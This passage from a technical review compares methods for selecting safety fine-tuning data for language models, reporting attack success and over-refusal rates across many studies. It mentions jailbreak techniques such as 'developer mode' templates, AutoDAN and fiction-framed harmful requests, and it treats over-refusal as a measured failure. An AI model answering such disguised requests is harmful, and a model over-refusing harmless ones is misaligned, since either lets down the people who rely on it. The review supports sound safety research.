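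Anti-greedy selection, which deliberately avoids feature coverage, averaged 13.2%, practically the same as random selection, and beat random selection on three of the six tests. Li and colleagues take this poor result as evidence that coverage matters, but if coverage were the main cause of safety, avoiding it should have done more damage. Prompt length may explain part of the pattern, since the prompts with the fewest features are probably short and direct, and the anti-greedy subset did well on two of the three tests of direct requests. Length cannot explain why the per-word rule, which also favours short prompts, did so well on jailbreaks. That rule probably finds something useful, perhaps requests that combine several harms in a few words.

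The size of the advantage is less certain. The comparison measured unsafe responses but not over-refusal. Li and colleagues also chose the training settings partly because those settings "clearly highlight[ed] the differences in the data". The learning rate was a tenth of the one in their main experiments.

### The full dataset and its two halves

The finished dataset, Less is Safer, contains 1,200 harmful requests that Li and colleagues picked from TRIDENT-Edge using the per-word rule, and 1,200 borderline harmless ones. For the harmless half, they used the same rule to pick starting prompts from another dataset. A language model then rewrote each prompt until a safety classifier flagged it and the same model, acting separately as a judge, found it harmless. One of the resulting prompts is a question about how to cover scratches from a broken bracelet with make-up so that nobody takes them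 for a sign of danger.

The next table shows the results for the Llama model, with unsafe and over-refusal rates averaged over all the benchmarks.

| Training set | Examples | Unsafe | Over-refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 82.3 |
| Selected harmful requests only | 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% | 60.3 |
| Borderline harmless requests only | 2,400 | 27.4% | 18.1% | 77.0 |
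| Random TRIDENT-Edge | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 64.3 |
| All of TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 67.0 |
| All of WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 79.4 |

The model fine-tuned on the Less is Safer subset had a much higher F1 than the model fine-tuned on a random subset of the same size, although the latter was slightly safer. The whole advantage came from over-refusing about half as often.

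The results for the separate halves show that this better balance comes from the borderline harmless examples, not from the choice of harmful ones. When Li and colleagues filled the whole budget with selected harmful requests, F1 fell to 60.3, below the random subset's 64.3, even though the selection retains a larger share of the safety features. The model was 0.2 points safer than one trained on the random subset, but its refusal rate on harmless requests was four points higher.

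Per-word selection had a clear advantage in the comparison of 1,200 examples, but almost none here. This comparison used a different source dataset, a subset twice as large and a higher learning rate, any of which could explain the change. A more direct test would combine 1,200 random harmful requests with the same 1,200 borderline harmless ones, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

On Qwen3.5 9B, the finished dataset again had the better F1, 87.1 against 76.9 for a random subset of TRIDENT-Edge. But its average unsafe rate was 9.7%, nearly twice the random subset's 5.1%. A developer who cares most about avoiding harmful responses might well prefer the random subset.

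### Refusals from every category of harm

Pham and colleagues used ready-made categories of harm instead of learned features. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus 50 to 1,000 examples from the 2,483-example safety set mentioned earlier.

Behaviour-aware sampling first uses a classifier to sort responses into refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, needless refusals of harmless requests, and ordinary helpful answers. In trials that each used 50 examples of one type, refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful output the most. A language model then assigns the examples to categories of harm, and the sampler draws an equal number of refusals of harmful requests from each category.

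The table shows attack success rates on SALAD-Bench jailbreaks, with confidence intervals where the sampling involves chance.

| Safety examples added | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.7 ± 2.5% | 38.7 ± 3.3% | 27.4 ± 3.7% | 14.4 ± 2.1% | 7.1 ± 0.9% |
| Equal numbers per category | 49.5 ± 1.8% | 37.1 ± 4.5% | 23.4 ± 1.1% | 13.3 ± 1.9% | 6.4 ± 0.6% |
| Refusals only, equal numbers per category | 46.9 ± 1.6% | 31.4 ± 4.1% | 20.4 ± 3.0% | 11.9 ± 1.5% | 6.3 ± 0.7% |

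The full method beat random selection at every size, by about seven points with 100 or 150 examples and by less than one point with 1,000. The intervals overlap at every size except 150 examples. On four other models, the method also had a lower average harm score than random selection in all eight comparisons.

Spreading the examples over categories accounted for only part of this improvement. With 100 examples, spreading them lowered attack success by 1.6 points, and restricting the choice to refusals lowered it by another 5.6. With 150 examples, the reductions were 4.0 and 3.0 points. The main comparison lacks a random sample of refusals, which would separate the two effects better. In a supplementary test, Pham and colleagues rewrote unsafe responses from another dataset as refusals. Random samples of these did better than random samples of that dataset's original safe responses at every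 size, so refusals help even when categories aren't balanced.

They also tried a version that takes the refusals nearest each category's average embedding. It did about as well as the equal draw at several sizes, but with 350 examples its attack success rate was 15.2%, against 10.5% for random selection. This was a single run, so the result may have been bad luck. The most typical refusals in a category may also be too much alike.

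The paper's headline result is a 41% reduction in harmfulness for 0.05% more training data. But the reduction matches a run with 100 added examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000, though still very little data.

### Preference pairs that point in different directions

A preference pair teaches through the contrast between two responses, so its request alone is not enough to measure how different it is from other pairs. Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, represent each pair by the difference

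$$z_i = h(x_i, y_i^{+}) - h(x_i, y_i^{-}),$$

where $h$ is the average of the model's last-layer activations over a response, $y_i^{+}$ is the preferred response and $y_i^{-}$ the rejected one. If two of these differences point the same way, training on both pairs should push the model in roughly the same direction, and the second pair adds little.

The pool combined five safety datasets for a total of 259,000 pairs, half of them from a single dataset. To make sure the smaller datasets are represented, the method first finds the 50 main directions of variation in the largest dataset. It then adds the directions that matter in each of the other datasets but that the first 50 do not capture. Each pair has a feature vector $\phi_i$ made from its squared coordinates along these directions. The length of this vector, $q_i$, measures the strength of the pair's signal.

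The method then looks for a subset $S$ that makes a determinant large:

$$\max_{S}\ \log\det(L_S + \varepsilon I), \qquad L_{ij} = q_i q_j \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi_i - \phi_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

For two pairs of strength 1 and similarity $K$ (the exponential term), the determinant of $L_S$ is $1 - K^2$. It is 0.99 when the similarity is 0.1, 0.19 when the similarity is 0.9, and zero for duplicates. A greedy procedure adds pairs one at a time, weighting the increase in the log-determinant by 0.9 and the strength of the pair by 0.1.

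Zhang and colleagues tested subsets of 10,000 and 30,000 pairs. The larger subset was 11.6% of the pool. The table gives attack success rates averaged over four benchmarks.

| Training pairs | Llama 3.2 3B, 10,000 | Llama 3.2 3B, 30,000 | Gemma 3 1B, 10,000 | Gemma 3 1B, 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.1% | 18.9% | 32.1% | 30.8% |
| K-means | 9.3% | 10.2% | 28.7% | 25.2% |
| Same features, no diversity term | 9.2% | 3.9% | 27.3% | 23.1% |
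| DOG-DPO | 4.4% | 3.4% | 23.5% | 22.8% |

Before this training, the rates were 25.4% for Llama and 38.5% for Gemma. Training on all 259,000 pairs lowered them to 2.3% and 25.6%. The selected 30,000 pairs therefore did slightly worse than the full pool on one model and slightly better on the other.

This is a much larger advantage over random selection than Less is Safer had, and it came without increasing refusals of harmless requests. In a test of such requests, the Llama model refused 15.7% after training on the 30,000 selected pairs and 16.0% after training on random ones. For Gemma, the rates were 22.3% and 24.4%. Selection also saved time, which careful selection often does not. Computing the activations took up to 24 minutes and choosing the subset took seconds. The whole process for Llama took under two hours, compared with almost 13 hours of training on the full pool.

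The diversity term helped most when the selected subset was small. It reduced average attack success by about four to five percentage points with 10,000 pairs, and by about half a point or less with 30,000. The effect may be larger on some tests. On one version of HarmBench that detects harmful responses by keywords, the Llama model's attack success rate with 30,000 pairs was 23.5% without the term and 9.0% with it. The paper lists a single random seed, so small differences are weak evidence.

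On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, random selection already worked well. Training on 30,000 random pairs reduced the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak method, from 81.7% to 6.5%, and DOG-DPO reduced it to 0.2%. DEITA, which selects pairs using a language model's scores for quality and complexity, reduced it only to 24.4%.

### Different from one another, but still relevant

An example can be unlike all the others because it is irrelevant to the problem. In *SPARD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a similar determinant to choose safety examples for a model learning school mathematics, but gave more weight to examples that resembled the fine-tuning data. That data included one harmful example for every ten mathematics problems.

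With the same training method, attack success averaged 15.9% for random safety examples, 16.5% for those most similar to the fine-tuning data, and 9.5% for a subset that was both similar and varied. In an earlier test, the rate was 68.8% with safety examples that had little in common with that data. It fell to 11.4% as similarity increased, then rose to 16.6% for the closest matches. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to redundancy, since the closest matches cover only a narrow range of harms.

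The harmful examples in the fine-tuning data probably explain much of the benefit of selecting safety examples by similarity. A safety example gets a high score if it resembles any one fine-tuning example, so a refusal of a request like those in the attack would score very well. If the fine-tuning data contained only harmless mathematics, there would be no harmful requests for the safety examples to match.

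### Harms that the measure cannot tell apart

Selecting for coverage can only separate cases that the chosen features or categories distinguish. For example, requests for a fake bank e-mail and for an appeal from a non-existent charity both count as fraud, so drawing equally from each category can select several requests of one kind and none of the other. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed list of harms is a limitation and suggest finer or adaptive categories.

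Learned features are finer, but they also miss distinctions. Li and colleagues continued training their autoencoder on a mixture of safety text and general text. Some of the new features were active on common jailbreak templates, such as instructions to enter a "developer mode". When they repeated the selection with this autoencoder, only 914 of the 2,400 examples matched the original dataset. On the Qwen model, the unsafe rate fell from 26.2% to 18.5% for S-Eval jailbreaks and from 8.0% to 2.7% for SALAD-Bench jailbreaks, but rose from 2.6% to 5.2% on Jailbreak-Distillation. The original features had probably missed some differences between jailbreaks. But F1 rose only from 87.1 to 88.0 on Qwen and fell from 82.3 to 79.4 on Llama, so very different subsets can give similar overall results.

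Counting features one by one also misses combinations. Suppose the subset already contains a harmful request presented as fiction and a plain request for a way to poison someone. Together they may cover the features for fiction and poisoning. A request to explain, "for a novel", how to poison a guest unnoticed would then add almost nothing to the count, even if the model refuses the plain request and answers the disguised one. A feature also counts as fully covered after a single prompt, even if one example is not enough to learn from.

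DOG-DPO squares the coordinates, which removes their sign, so two pairs that push the model in opposite directions can look identical along the main directions. In one pair, the preferred response might be a refusal to write a fake bank e-mail, and in the other, a helpful answer rather than a needless refusal. The model needs to learn from both, but the method could treat the second pair as a duplicate. It also reduces the weight of pairs that are unusual for their dataset along the added directions. Zhang and colleagues do this to suppress noise, but it could also reduce the weight of pairs that cover rare harms.

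A varied subset may also contain many requests that the model already handles well. The per-word rule counts features without checking how the model being trained responds, which let Li and colleagues use one dataset for two models without scoring the examples again. But this also means the rule can select an unusual request that the model always refuses over a more ordinary one that the model always answers.

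## Selecting examples the model finds hard

A safety example probably teaches a model most when the model currently responds to it wrongly. Difficulty-based methods therefore test the model on each candidate example and keep those it fails or nearly fails.

### Loss as a difficulty score

The simplest difficulty score is the model's loss on the dataset's reference response, divided by the number of tokens so that long responses don't score higher just because they are long. Computing the score takes one forward pass per example and no text generation. But a high loss only means that the model was unlikely to produce that particular text, which can happen for very different reasons.

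Suppose a model gives each of three reference responses a total probability of 0.001, so that each has a total loss of 6.9. The first refuses to write a fake bank email, which the model nearly always writes, so the example is informative. The second wrongly refuses a question about robbery laws in Kentucky, which the model answers, so training on it would teach over-refusal. The third refuses a request that the model also always refuses, but in stiffer words than the model uses, so training on it would mostly change the model's phrasing. Because the three losses are equal, they don't distinguish these cases, and selecting the examples with the highest loss would include all three.

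### A drop in the intention to refuse

Other scores try to measure refusal itself. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, developed one for reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they respond. They used a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations $h_j$ at token $j$ and estimates the probability of a refusal:

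$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h_j) = \sigma(w^\top h_j + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They trained the probe on 256 examples, using refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, and it was over 95% accurate on held-out examples.

They then applied the probe to every token of the reasoning. In models that often complied with harmful requests, the refusal score rose, levelled off, and fell sharply at the last few tokens before the response. Safer models showed little or no drop. The selection method, Cliff-as-a-Judge, scores each example by the size of the drop,

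$$\text{MS} = I - I',$$

where $I$ is the level during the reasoning and $I'$ the level at the end. It keeps the examples with the largest drops. The numbers below are invented.

| Request | During reasoning | At the end | Drop | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the lock on a neighbour's door | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 | refuses |
| Explain, "for a novel", how to poison a guest | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 | complies |
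| Write an appeal for a charity that does not exist | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 | complies |

The method would keep the poisoning request and rightly drop the lock-picking one. But it would also drop the charity appeal, which the model never recognised as harmful. Cliff-as-a-Judge is therefore best at finding requests that a model recognises as harmful but answers anyway, and it may miss unfamiliar kinds of harm.

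It is also uncertain whether the probe measures an intention to refuse. It was trained only on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it may partly detect a harmful subject. The evidence that the final drop in the refusal score matters is stronger. When Yin and colleagues switched off the 3% of attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) that lowered the score most, attack success fell below 10%.

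The selection method was tested by fine-tuning two reasoning models on subsets of a 40,000-example set from WildJailbreak. Besides the method's own selection, two subsets contained the cases that keyword matching or Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged as unsafe. The table gives attack success rates.

| Training examples | JailbreakBench, Llama 8B | JailbreakBench, Qwen 7B | WildJailbreak, Llama 8B | WildJailbreak, Qwen 7B |
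|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All, about 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Keyword matching, 21,566 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama Guard, 5,616 | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Largest drops, 700 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Yin and colleagues call the 700-example models "comparable" in safety to models trained on the full set. The 700 examples removed most of the unsafe behaviour, but attack success was still two to six times as high as with the full set.

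The comparison did not include a random subset of 700 examples, so it is unclear how much the choice of examples contributed. A random subset might have done well, since Li and colleagues found that 2,400 random examples worked as well as all of WildJailbreak on one model. These reasoning models also seem to recognise many harmful requests already, and in *Safety at One Shot* a single refusal example was enough to restore that kind of hidden ability.

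Training on the 700-example subset preserved slightly more general ability than training on the full set. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the Qwen model scored 45.4% before safety training, 42.9% after training on the full set and 44.7% after training on the subset. But training on the subset took only 175 steps, compared with about 10,000 for the full set, so any subset of that size might have done less damage. The comparison did not measure over-refusal.

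### The gap between the model's response and a refusal

*DataRx* (August 2026) is about safety examples that are mixed into task data. Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the difficulty of the examples matters. They gave three safety-trained models harmful requests from the Aegis dataset and separated the requests each model refused from those it answered unsafely. They then paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal as its reference response. For all three models, fine-tuning on the requests the model had answered unsafely led to lower attack success than fine-tuning on those it had refused. The wording of the refusals cannot explain this difference, because it was the same for every request.

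The full method replaces this yes-or-no test with a continuous score. It starts from 100 refusals and 100 harmful answers, and averages the model's activations at the final token of each group to get two centres for every layer $l$, $C_l^{\text{refuse}}$ and $C_l^{\text{comply}}$. The refusal signal of a request $x$ with a response $y$ is

$$R(x, y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h_l(x,y),\, C_l^{\text{refuse}}\big) - \cos\big(h_l(x,y),\, C_l^{\text{comply}}\big)\Big],$$

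where $h_l(x,y)$ is the activation at the final token and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The model then writes its own response to each candidate request, and the score is the difference

$$\text{score} = R(x, y^{\text{reference}}) - R(x, y^{\text{own}}).$$

Three of the paper's cases show what this score rewards.

| Request | Reference response | Model's own response | Reference signal | Own signal | Score |
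|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to deface Mount Rushmore | refusal | warning, then harmful suggestions | 0.140 | −0.100 | 0.240 |
| How to rob the Louvre | refusal | refusal | 0.148 | 0.172 | −0.024 |
| How to slip an insect into someone's food | goes along with the request | refusal | −0.108 | 0.164 | −0.271 |

The insect example has a bad reference response. Loss would probably rank it as hard, since the model refuses and the reference does not, but *DataRx* ranks it near the bottom, which is a clear advantage over loss. However, the score does not measure how serious a harm is. The top-ranked cases in the paper concern defacing a monument and insulting someone's appearance.

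Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on seven tasks, adding one safety example for every hundred task examples. The next table shows attack success averaged over the tasks and three benchmarks. "Refusals by category" is the method of Pham and colleagues.

| Source and selection | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety examples | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
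| BeaverTails, refusals by category | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, *DataRx* | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, refusals by category | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, *DataRx* | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than adding none, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to noisy examples. Random selection is therefore a weak baseline here. *DataRx* selects only from refusals of harmful requests, while the random sample can include harmful answers. The category method also selects only from refusals, so it is a fairer comparison. *DataRx* beat it by 9 to 14 points on BeaverTails but by only 1 to 3 points on Aegis. Elsewhere in the paper, the Llama averages for *DataRx* are 17.2% and 5.5% instead of 13.7% and 4.3%, which would reduce its advantage on Aegis to about half a point for that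 model.

In a separate test of whether it helps to consider the model's own response, Zhang and colleagues chose 100 examples by the reference signal alone, then 100 by the difference between the two signals. Using the difference lowered average attack success in all six combinations of model and dataset. For Llama, it fell from 6.7% to 3.2% with BeaverTails and from 3.4% to 0.7% with Aegis. Safer models generally also refused more harmless requests, so part of the improvement may come from refusing more often overall.

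### Keeping the responses with top marks

An AI judge can instead grade the reference responses, which measures quality rather than difficulty. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu et al., 2026) used this approach to build a 1,000-example safety set for reasoning models.

One study collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories of harm. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then received each request with a written policy for its category and produced a chain of reasoning and a response. GPT-4o graded each result from 0 to 10 on safety, use of the policy and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three.

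To reduce these to 1,000, Wang and colleagues repeatedly removed the example with the highest value of

$$P_{\text{discard}}(x) = p_{\text{source}}(x) \cdot p_{\text{category}}(x),$$

where the two factors are the shares of the remaining examples that come from the same source and the same category. If either share is below average, the value is zero. An example from a source with a 20% share and a category with a 30% share gets 0.06, while one from a category with a 2% share gets zero and stays. This protects small categories, but only after the grading step has removed 94% of the examples without any such protection.

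Selecting for top marks may favour easy requests, because DeepSeek-R1 is more likely to respond perfectly when the harm is obvious. *SafeChain* (2025), another safety dataset for reasoning models, has a stronger bias towards easy requests. *SafeChain* sampled 50,000 requests from WildJailbreak, generated five responses to each with a reasoning model, and kept only the requests for which all five were safe, which removed the ones a difficulty-based method would look for.

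Wang and colleagues compared several training sets on reasoning models based on Qwen2.5. The table shows the average share of safe responses on four benchmarks.

| Training set | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 45.4% |
| *SafeChain*, random 1,000 | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| *SafeChain*, all 40,000 | 71.3% | 70.6% |
| *STAR-1*, 1,000 with medium grades | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| *STAR-1*, 1,000 with top grades | 90.3% | 93.3% |
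| *STAR-1*, top grades, reasoning removed | 54.1% | 79.2% |

Forty times as much *SafeChain* data added only three to five points, so the content of these sets mattered far more than their size. But the large advantage of *STAR-1* over *SafeChain* is not evidence for selection, because the two sets have different requests and their responses were written differently. Comparing top-graded with medium-graded examples is closer to a test of selection. Training on the top-graded examples gave a gain of 14 points on the smaller model and 9 on the larger. A random 1,000 of the 40,961 graded examples would have been a better control.

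Written reasoning in the training examples accounted for much of the gain on the smaller model. Ordinary chat models, which do not reason before responding, became less safe with it than when trained on the responses alone. An 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model gave 97.7% safe responses after training on the responses alone and 91.4% with the reasoning included. The best examples for one kind of model can therefore be a poor choice for another.

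Fine-tuning on the *STAR-1* examples also caused over-refusal. Wang and colleagues wrote harmless variants of the requests and added as many as 915 of them, with helpful answers, to the training data. On average across two models, refusals of borderline harmless requests fell from 31.1% to 21.9%, but the share of safe responses to harmful requests also fell, from 94.0% to 90.3%.

### Hard preference pairs

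For a preference pair, difficulty means that a model can barely tell the preferred response from the rejected one. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, measured this with a quantity from direct preference optimisation (DPO). A model trained with DPO has an implicit reward for each response,

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

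where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before DPO and $\beta$ is a constant. The reward is positive if DPO made the response more likely. The gap for a pair is

$$\Delta r = r(x, y^{+}) - r(x, y^{-}).$$

Qi and colleagues keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They argue that these pairs change the model more because the DPO gradient contains the factor $\sigma(-\Delta r)$, which is 0.5 for a gap of zero and only 0.02 for a gap of 4. But they compute the gaps with a separate model that has already had DPO training, and the argument strictly applies only to gaps in the model being trained. The factor also rises towards 1 for large negative gaps, where the model favours the rejected response. These pairs come first in the ranking, and some of them will be mislabelled.

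The safety evidence for this method is indirect. Qi and colleagues trained reward models on the selected pairs and tested whether these models could pick the better of two responses. In the safety part of that test, models trained on the selected tenth were more accurate than those trained on a random tenth or on the full data, for all four datasets. For one of the datasets, Skywork, accuracy was 84.5% with the selected pairs, 77.8% with random ones and 80.1% with all the data. Qi and colleagues also trained language models on the pairs, but tested those only for general helpfulness, so they did not measure compliance with harmful requests.

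The method can also fail when the subset is very small. On the SHP dataset, safety accuracy fell from 80.6% with the hardest 10% of pairs to 61.8% with the hardest 5%. Guessing would give about 50%. There was no random 5% subset for comparison, so the drop might be due to the subset's size or to the quality of the hardest pairs.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends the opposite policy, which is to discard the hardest pairs. Gao and colleagues trained models on one half of a preference dataset and computed the loss for each pair in the other half, $-\log \sigma(\Delta r)$, which is large exactly when the gap is small or negative. The two papers rank pairs by essentially the same quantity, but compute it with different models. When Gao and colleagues discarded the hardest 40% to 50% of the pairs, four models trained on the rest were more helpful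 than when trained on all the pairs.

Wrong labels are an obvious explanation, so Gao and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of pairs. This did not help, and they concluded that label errors were not the main cause. However, swapping every label should help only if more than half are wrong; if a quarter were wrong, the swap would correct that quarter and spoil the rest. Gao and colleagues suggest instead that the hardest pairs are too difficult for a model of a given size to learn. Consistent with this, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model, though none of these tests measured safety.

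The two results may be compatible. Qi and colleagues also tested Gao and colleagues' method, which they describe as favouring easy pairs, meaning those with a large margin. When each method selected a tenth of the data, the hard pairs scored about one to five points higher on the safety part of the reward-model test on all four datasets. But Gao and colleagues keep at least half of the pairs, and a model may learn little from a tenth made up of easy ones. Harder pairs may therefore be better for a small subset even if they aren't worth adding to a large one.

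Safety data need particular caution because their labels often don't show which responses are safe. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, checked two popular preference datasets with an AI judge. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the judge rated 82.2% of the preferred responses unsafe, since the label only marks the safer of two responses. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, it rated 87.2% of the rejected responses safe. In one HH-RLHF pair, the user asks for a senator's home address, and the rejected response is the refusal. A safety-trained model would probably favour that refusal, so the pair would have a negative gap, and the small-gap method might select it among the first.

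### Training from easy to hard

Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, which reduced 92,840 pairs to 10,931. They used difficulty to decide the order of training, not which pairs to discard. The model first writes its own response $\hat{y}$ to each request, and a small embedding model $e$ compares it with the two responses in the pair:

$$m = \cos\big(e(\hat{y}), e(y^{+})\big) - \cos\big(e(\hat{y}), e(y^{-})\big).$$

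A high value means that the model already responds much like the safe example, so the pair is easy. Training goes through three equal groups of pairs, from easiest to hardest. Within each group, it starts with the easiest pairs and gradually adds the rest, with half of them available after a quarter of the steps. After each group, the newly trained model replaces the reference model in the DPO loss.

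The experiments used models whose refusals had been deliberately removed. With all the training data, standard DPO left a harmful response rate of 23.5%, averaged over three models and three benchmarks, compared with 9.9% for the curriculum. Refusals of harmless requests stayed close to zero. The next table gives the rates of harmful responses after training on fewer pairs.

| Training | Llama, SorryBench | Llama, AdvBench | Llama, HEx-PHI | Qwen, SorryBench | Qwen, AdvBench | Qwen, HEx-PHI |
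|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, all pairs | 28.0% | 18.7% | 24.0% | 29.6% | 38.5% | 30.7% |
| Curriculum, 50% | 19.8% | 6.0% | 11.0% | 45.8% | 53.3% | 39.0% |
| Curriculum, 75% | 16.4% | 4.4% | 10.0% | 21.1% | 13.5% | 13.7% |
| Curriculum, all pairs | 18.7% | 5.4% | 10.0% | 8.9% | 0.4% | 2.7% |

With 75% of the pairs, the curriculum beat standard training on the full set in all six comparisons. This is direct evidence about safety, but it doesn't support keeping hard examples, because Kumar and colleagues drew the smaller sets at random from each of the three difficulty groups. The table also has no standard DPO run on 75% of the pairs. The improvement therefore probably comes from the order of training and the changing reference model.

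Comparing the curriculum runs with one another gives a better idea of the effect of discarding pairs. Llama did no worse with a quarter of the pairs removed, but Qwen's rate on AdvBench rose from 0.4% to 13.5%. Some of that rise may be chance, because each figure comes from a single run. In the main experiment, which used a slightly different split of the data, Qwen's rate with all the training pairs averaged 9.7% over three runs.

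On a larger dataset of 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails, training on half of the pairs worked nearly as well as training on all of them. Qwen's average rate of harmful responses was 24.4% with half of the pairs and 23.2% with all of them, compared with 58.5% for standard DPO on the full set. But this dataset had about ten pairs for every distinct request, so a random half probably still contained most of the requests.

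The curriculum also helped with kinds of harm that were scarce in the training data. It reduced harmful responses from 29.7% to 7.5% for categories that each made up less than 5% of the training requests, and from 16.5% to 4.4% for the more common categories. Both are cuts of about three quarters, so the proportional benefit was similar for scarce and common harms. These figures come from training on all the pairs, and Kumar and colleagues do not report the same breakdown for the smaller subsets.

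## Selecting by estimated effect on the trained model

A difficulty score identifies requests that a model gets wrong, while influence methods try to estimate how training on one example would change the model's responses to other requests. These methods score a candidate by how much training on it would lower the loss on chosen target examples, such as a few hundred harmful requests paired with good refusals.

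### Gradients and dot products

A model's loss on an example $z$ depends on all of its parameters $\theta$. The gradient, $\nabla L(z;\theta)$, is a list with one number per parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A training step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(z;\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a small step, the loss on a target example $z'$ becomes approximately

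$$L(z';\theta_{\text{new}}) \approx L(z';\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z';\theta).$$

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. Training on $z$ also lowers the loss on $z'$ if the dot product is positive, and raises it if the dot product is negative.

TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up these estimated effects over $T$ saved versions of the model. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, write its score as

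$$I_{\text{TracIn}}(z,z') = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t\,\nabla L(z;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z';\theta_t).$$

LESS (2024) adapts this idea to choosing instruction data. It replaces the dot product with cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on the size of the gradients, so answer length doesn't dominate the ranking. It then selects the 5% of candidates whose gradients are most similar to those of a small target set.

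### The classical influence function

An older approach starts from a finished model. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), influence functions began in robust statistics in the 1970s and entered deep learning in 2017. Suppose training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss $J$. Giving one example a little extra weight $\epsilon$ moves the minimum to

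$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\ J(\theta) + \epsilon L(z;\theta).$$

The gradient of this whole expression is zero at the new minimum. Differentiating that condition shows how the parameters move:

$$\left.\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}\right|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z;\theta^*).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The rate at which the loss on a target falls is therefore

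$$I(z,z') = \nabla L(z';\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z;\theta^*).$$

Setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes the example from a training set of size $N$, so the same formula estimates the effect of deleting it.

The classical score differs from a plain dot product only in the inverse Hessian, which gives more weight to directions in which the loss is flat. Suppose both gradients are $(1,1)$, and the curvature is 10 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second. The dot product is 2, with equal contributions from both directions. The classical score is $1/10 + 1/0.1 = 10.1$, almost all of it from the second direction, where the loss is flatter and a small change in the gradient moves the minimum a long way.

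The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so nobody can compute it in full, let alone invert it. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes iterative solvers, which estimate the product of the inverse Hessian and a single vector, and K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian using much smaller matrices for each layer. Researchers also use damping, which adds a constant to the Hessian's diagonal to keep the inverse stable, as in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024).

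Most recent work on language models uses gradients alone, according to *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024). Even these are too large to store without compression. At two bytes per parameter, one gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes, so gradients for 11,604 examples would need about 186 terabytes. Reddy and colleagues therefore compress the gradients with a technique that has worked for 70-billion-parameter models. They omit the correction for curvature because they only need to rank the examples.

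### How well the estimates match retraining

The classical formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, which fine-tuning rarely does. TracIn and similar methods avoid this assumption, but they extrapolate from small steps. Many also assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which scales each parameter's step separately and carries momentum from one step to the next.

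In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates against actual retraining. They replayed a training run with one example left out of one step, measured the change in loss on validation examples, and repeated this for other examples. They then ranked the examples by this change and compared the ranking with the estimated one. The table gives the rank correlations for Llama 3.2 1B fine-tuned on Alpaca, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

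| Learning rate | Estimate that assumes plain gradient descent | Estimate that models AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.000002 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

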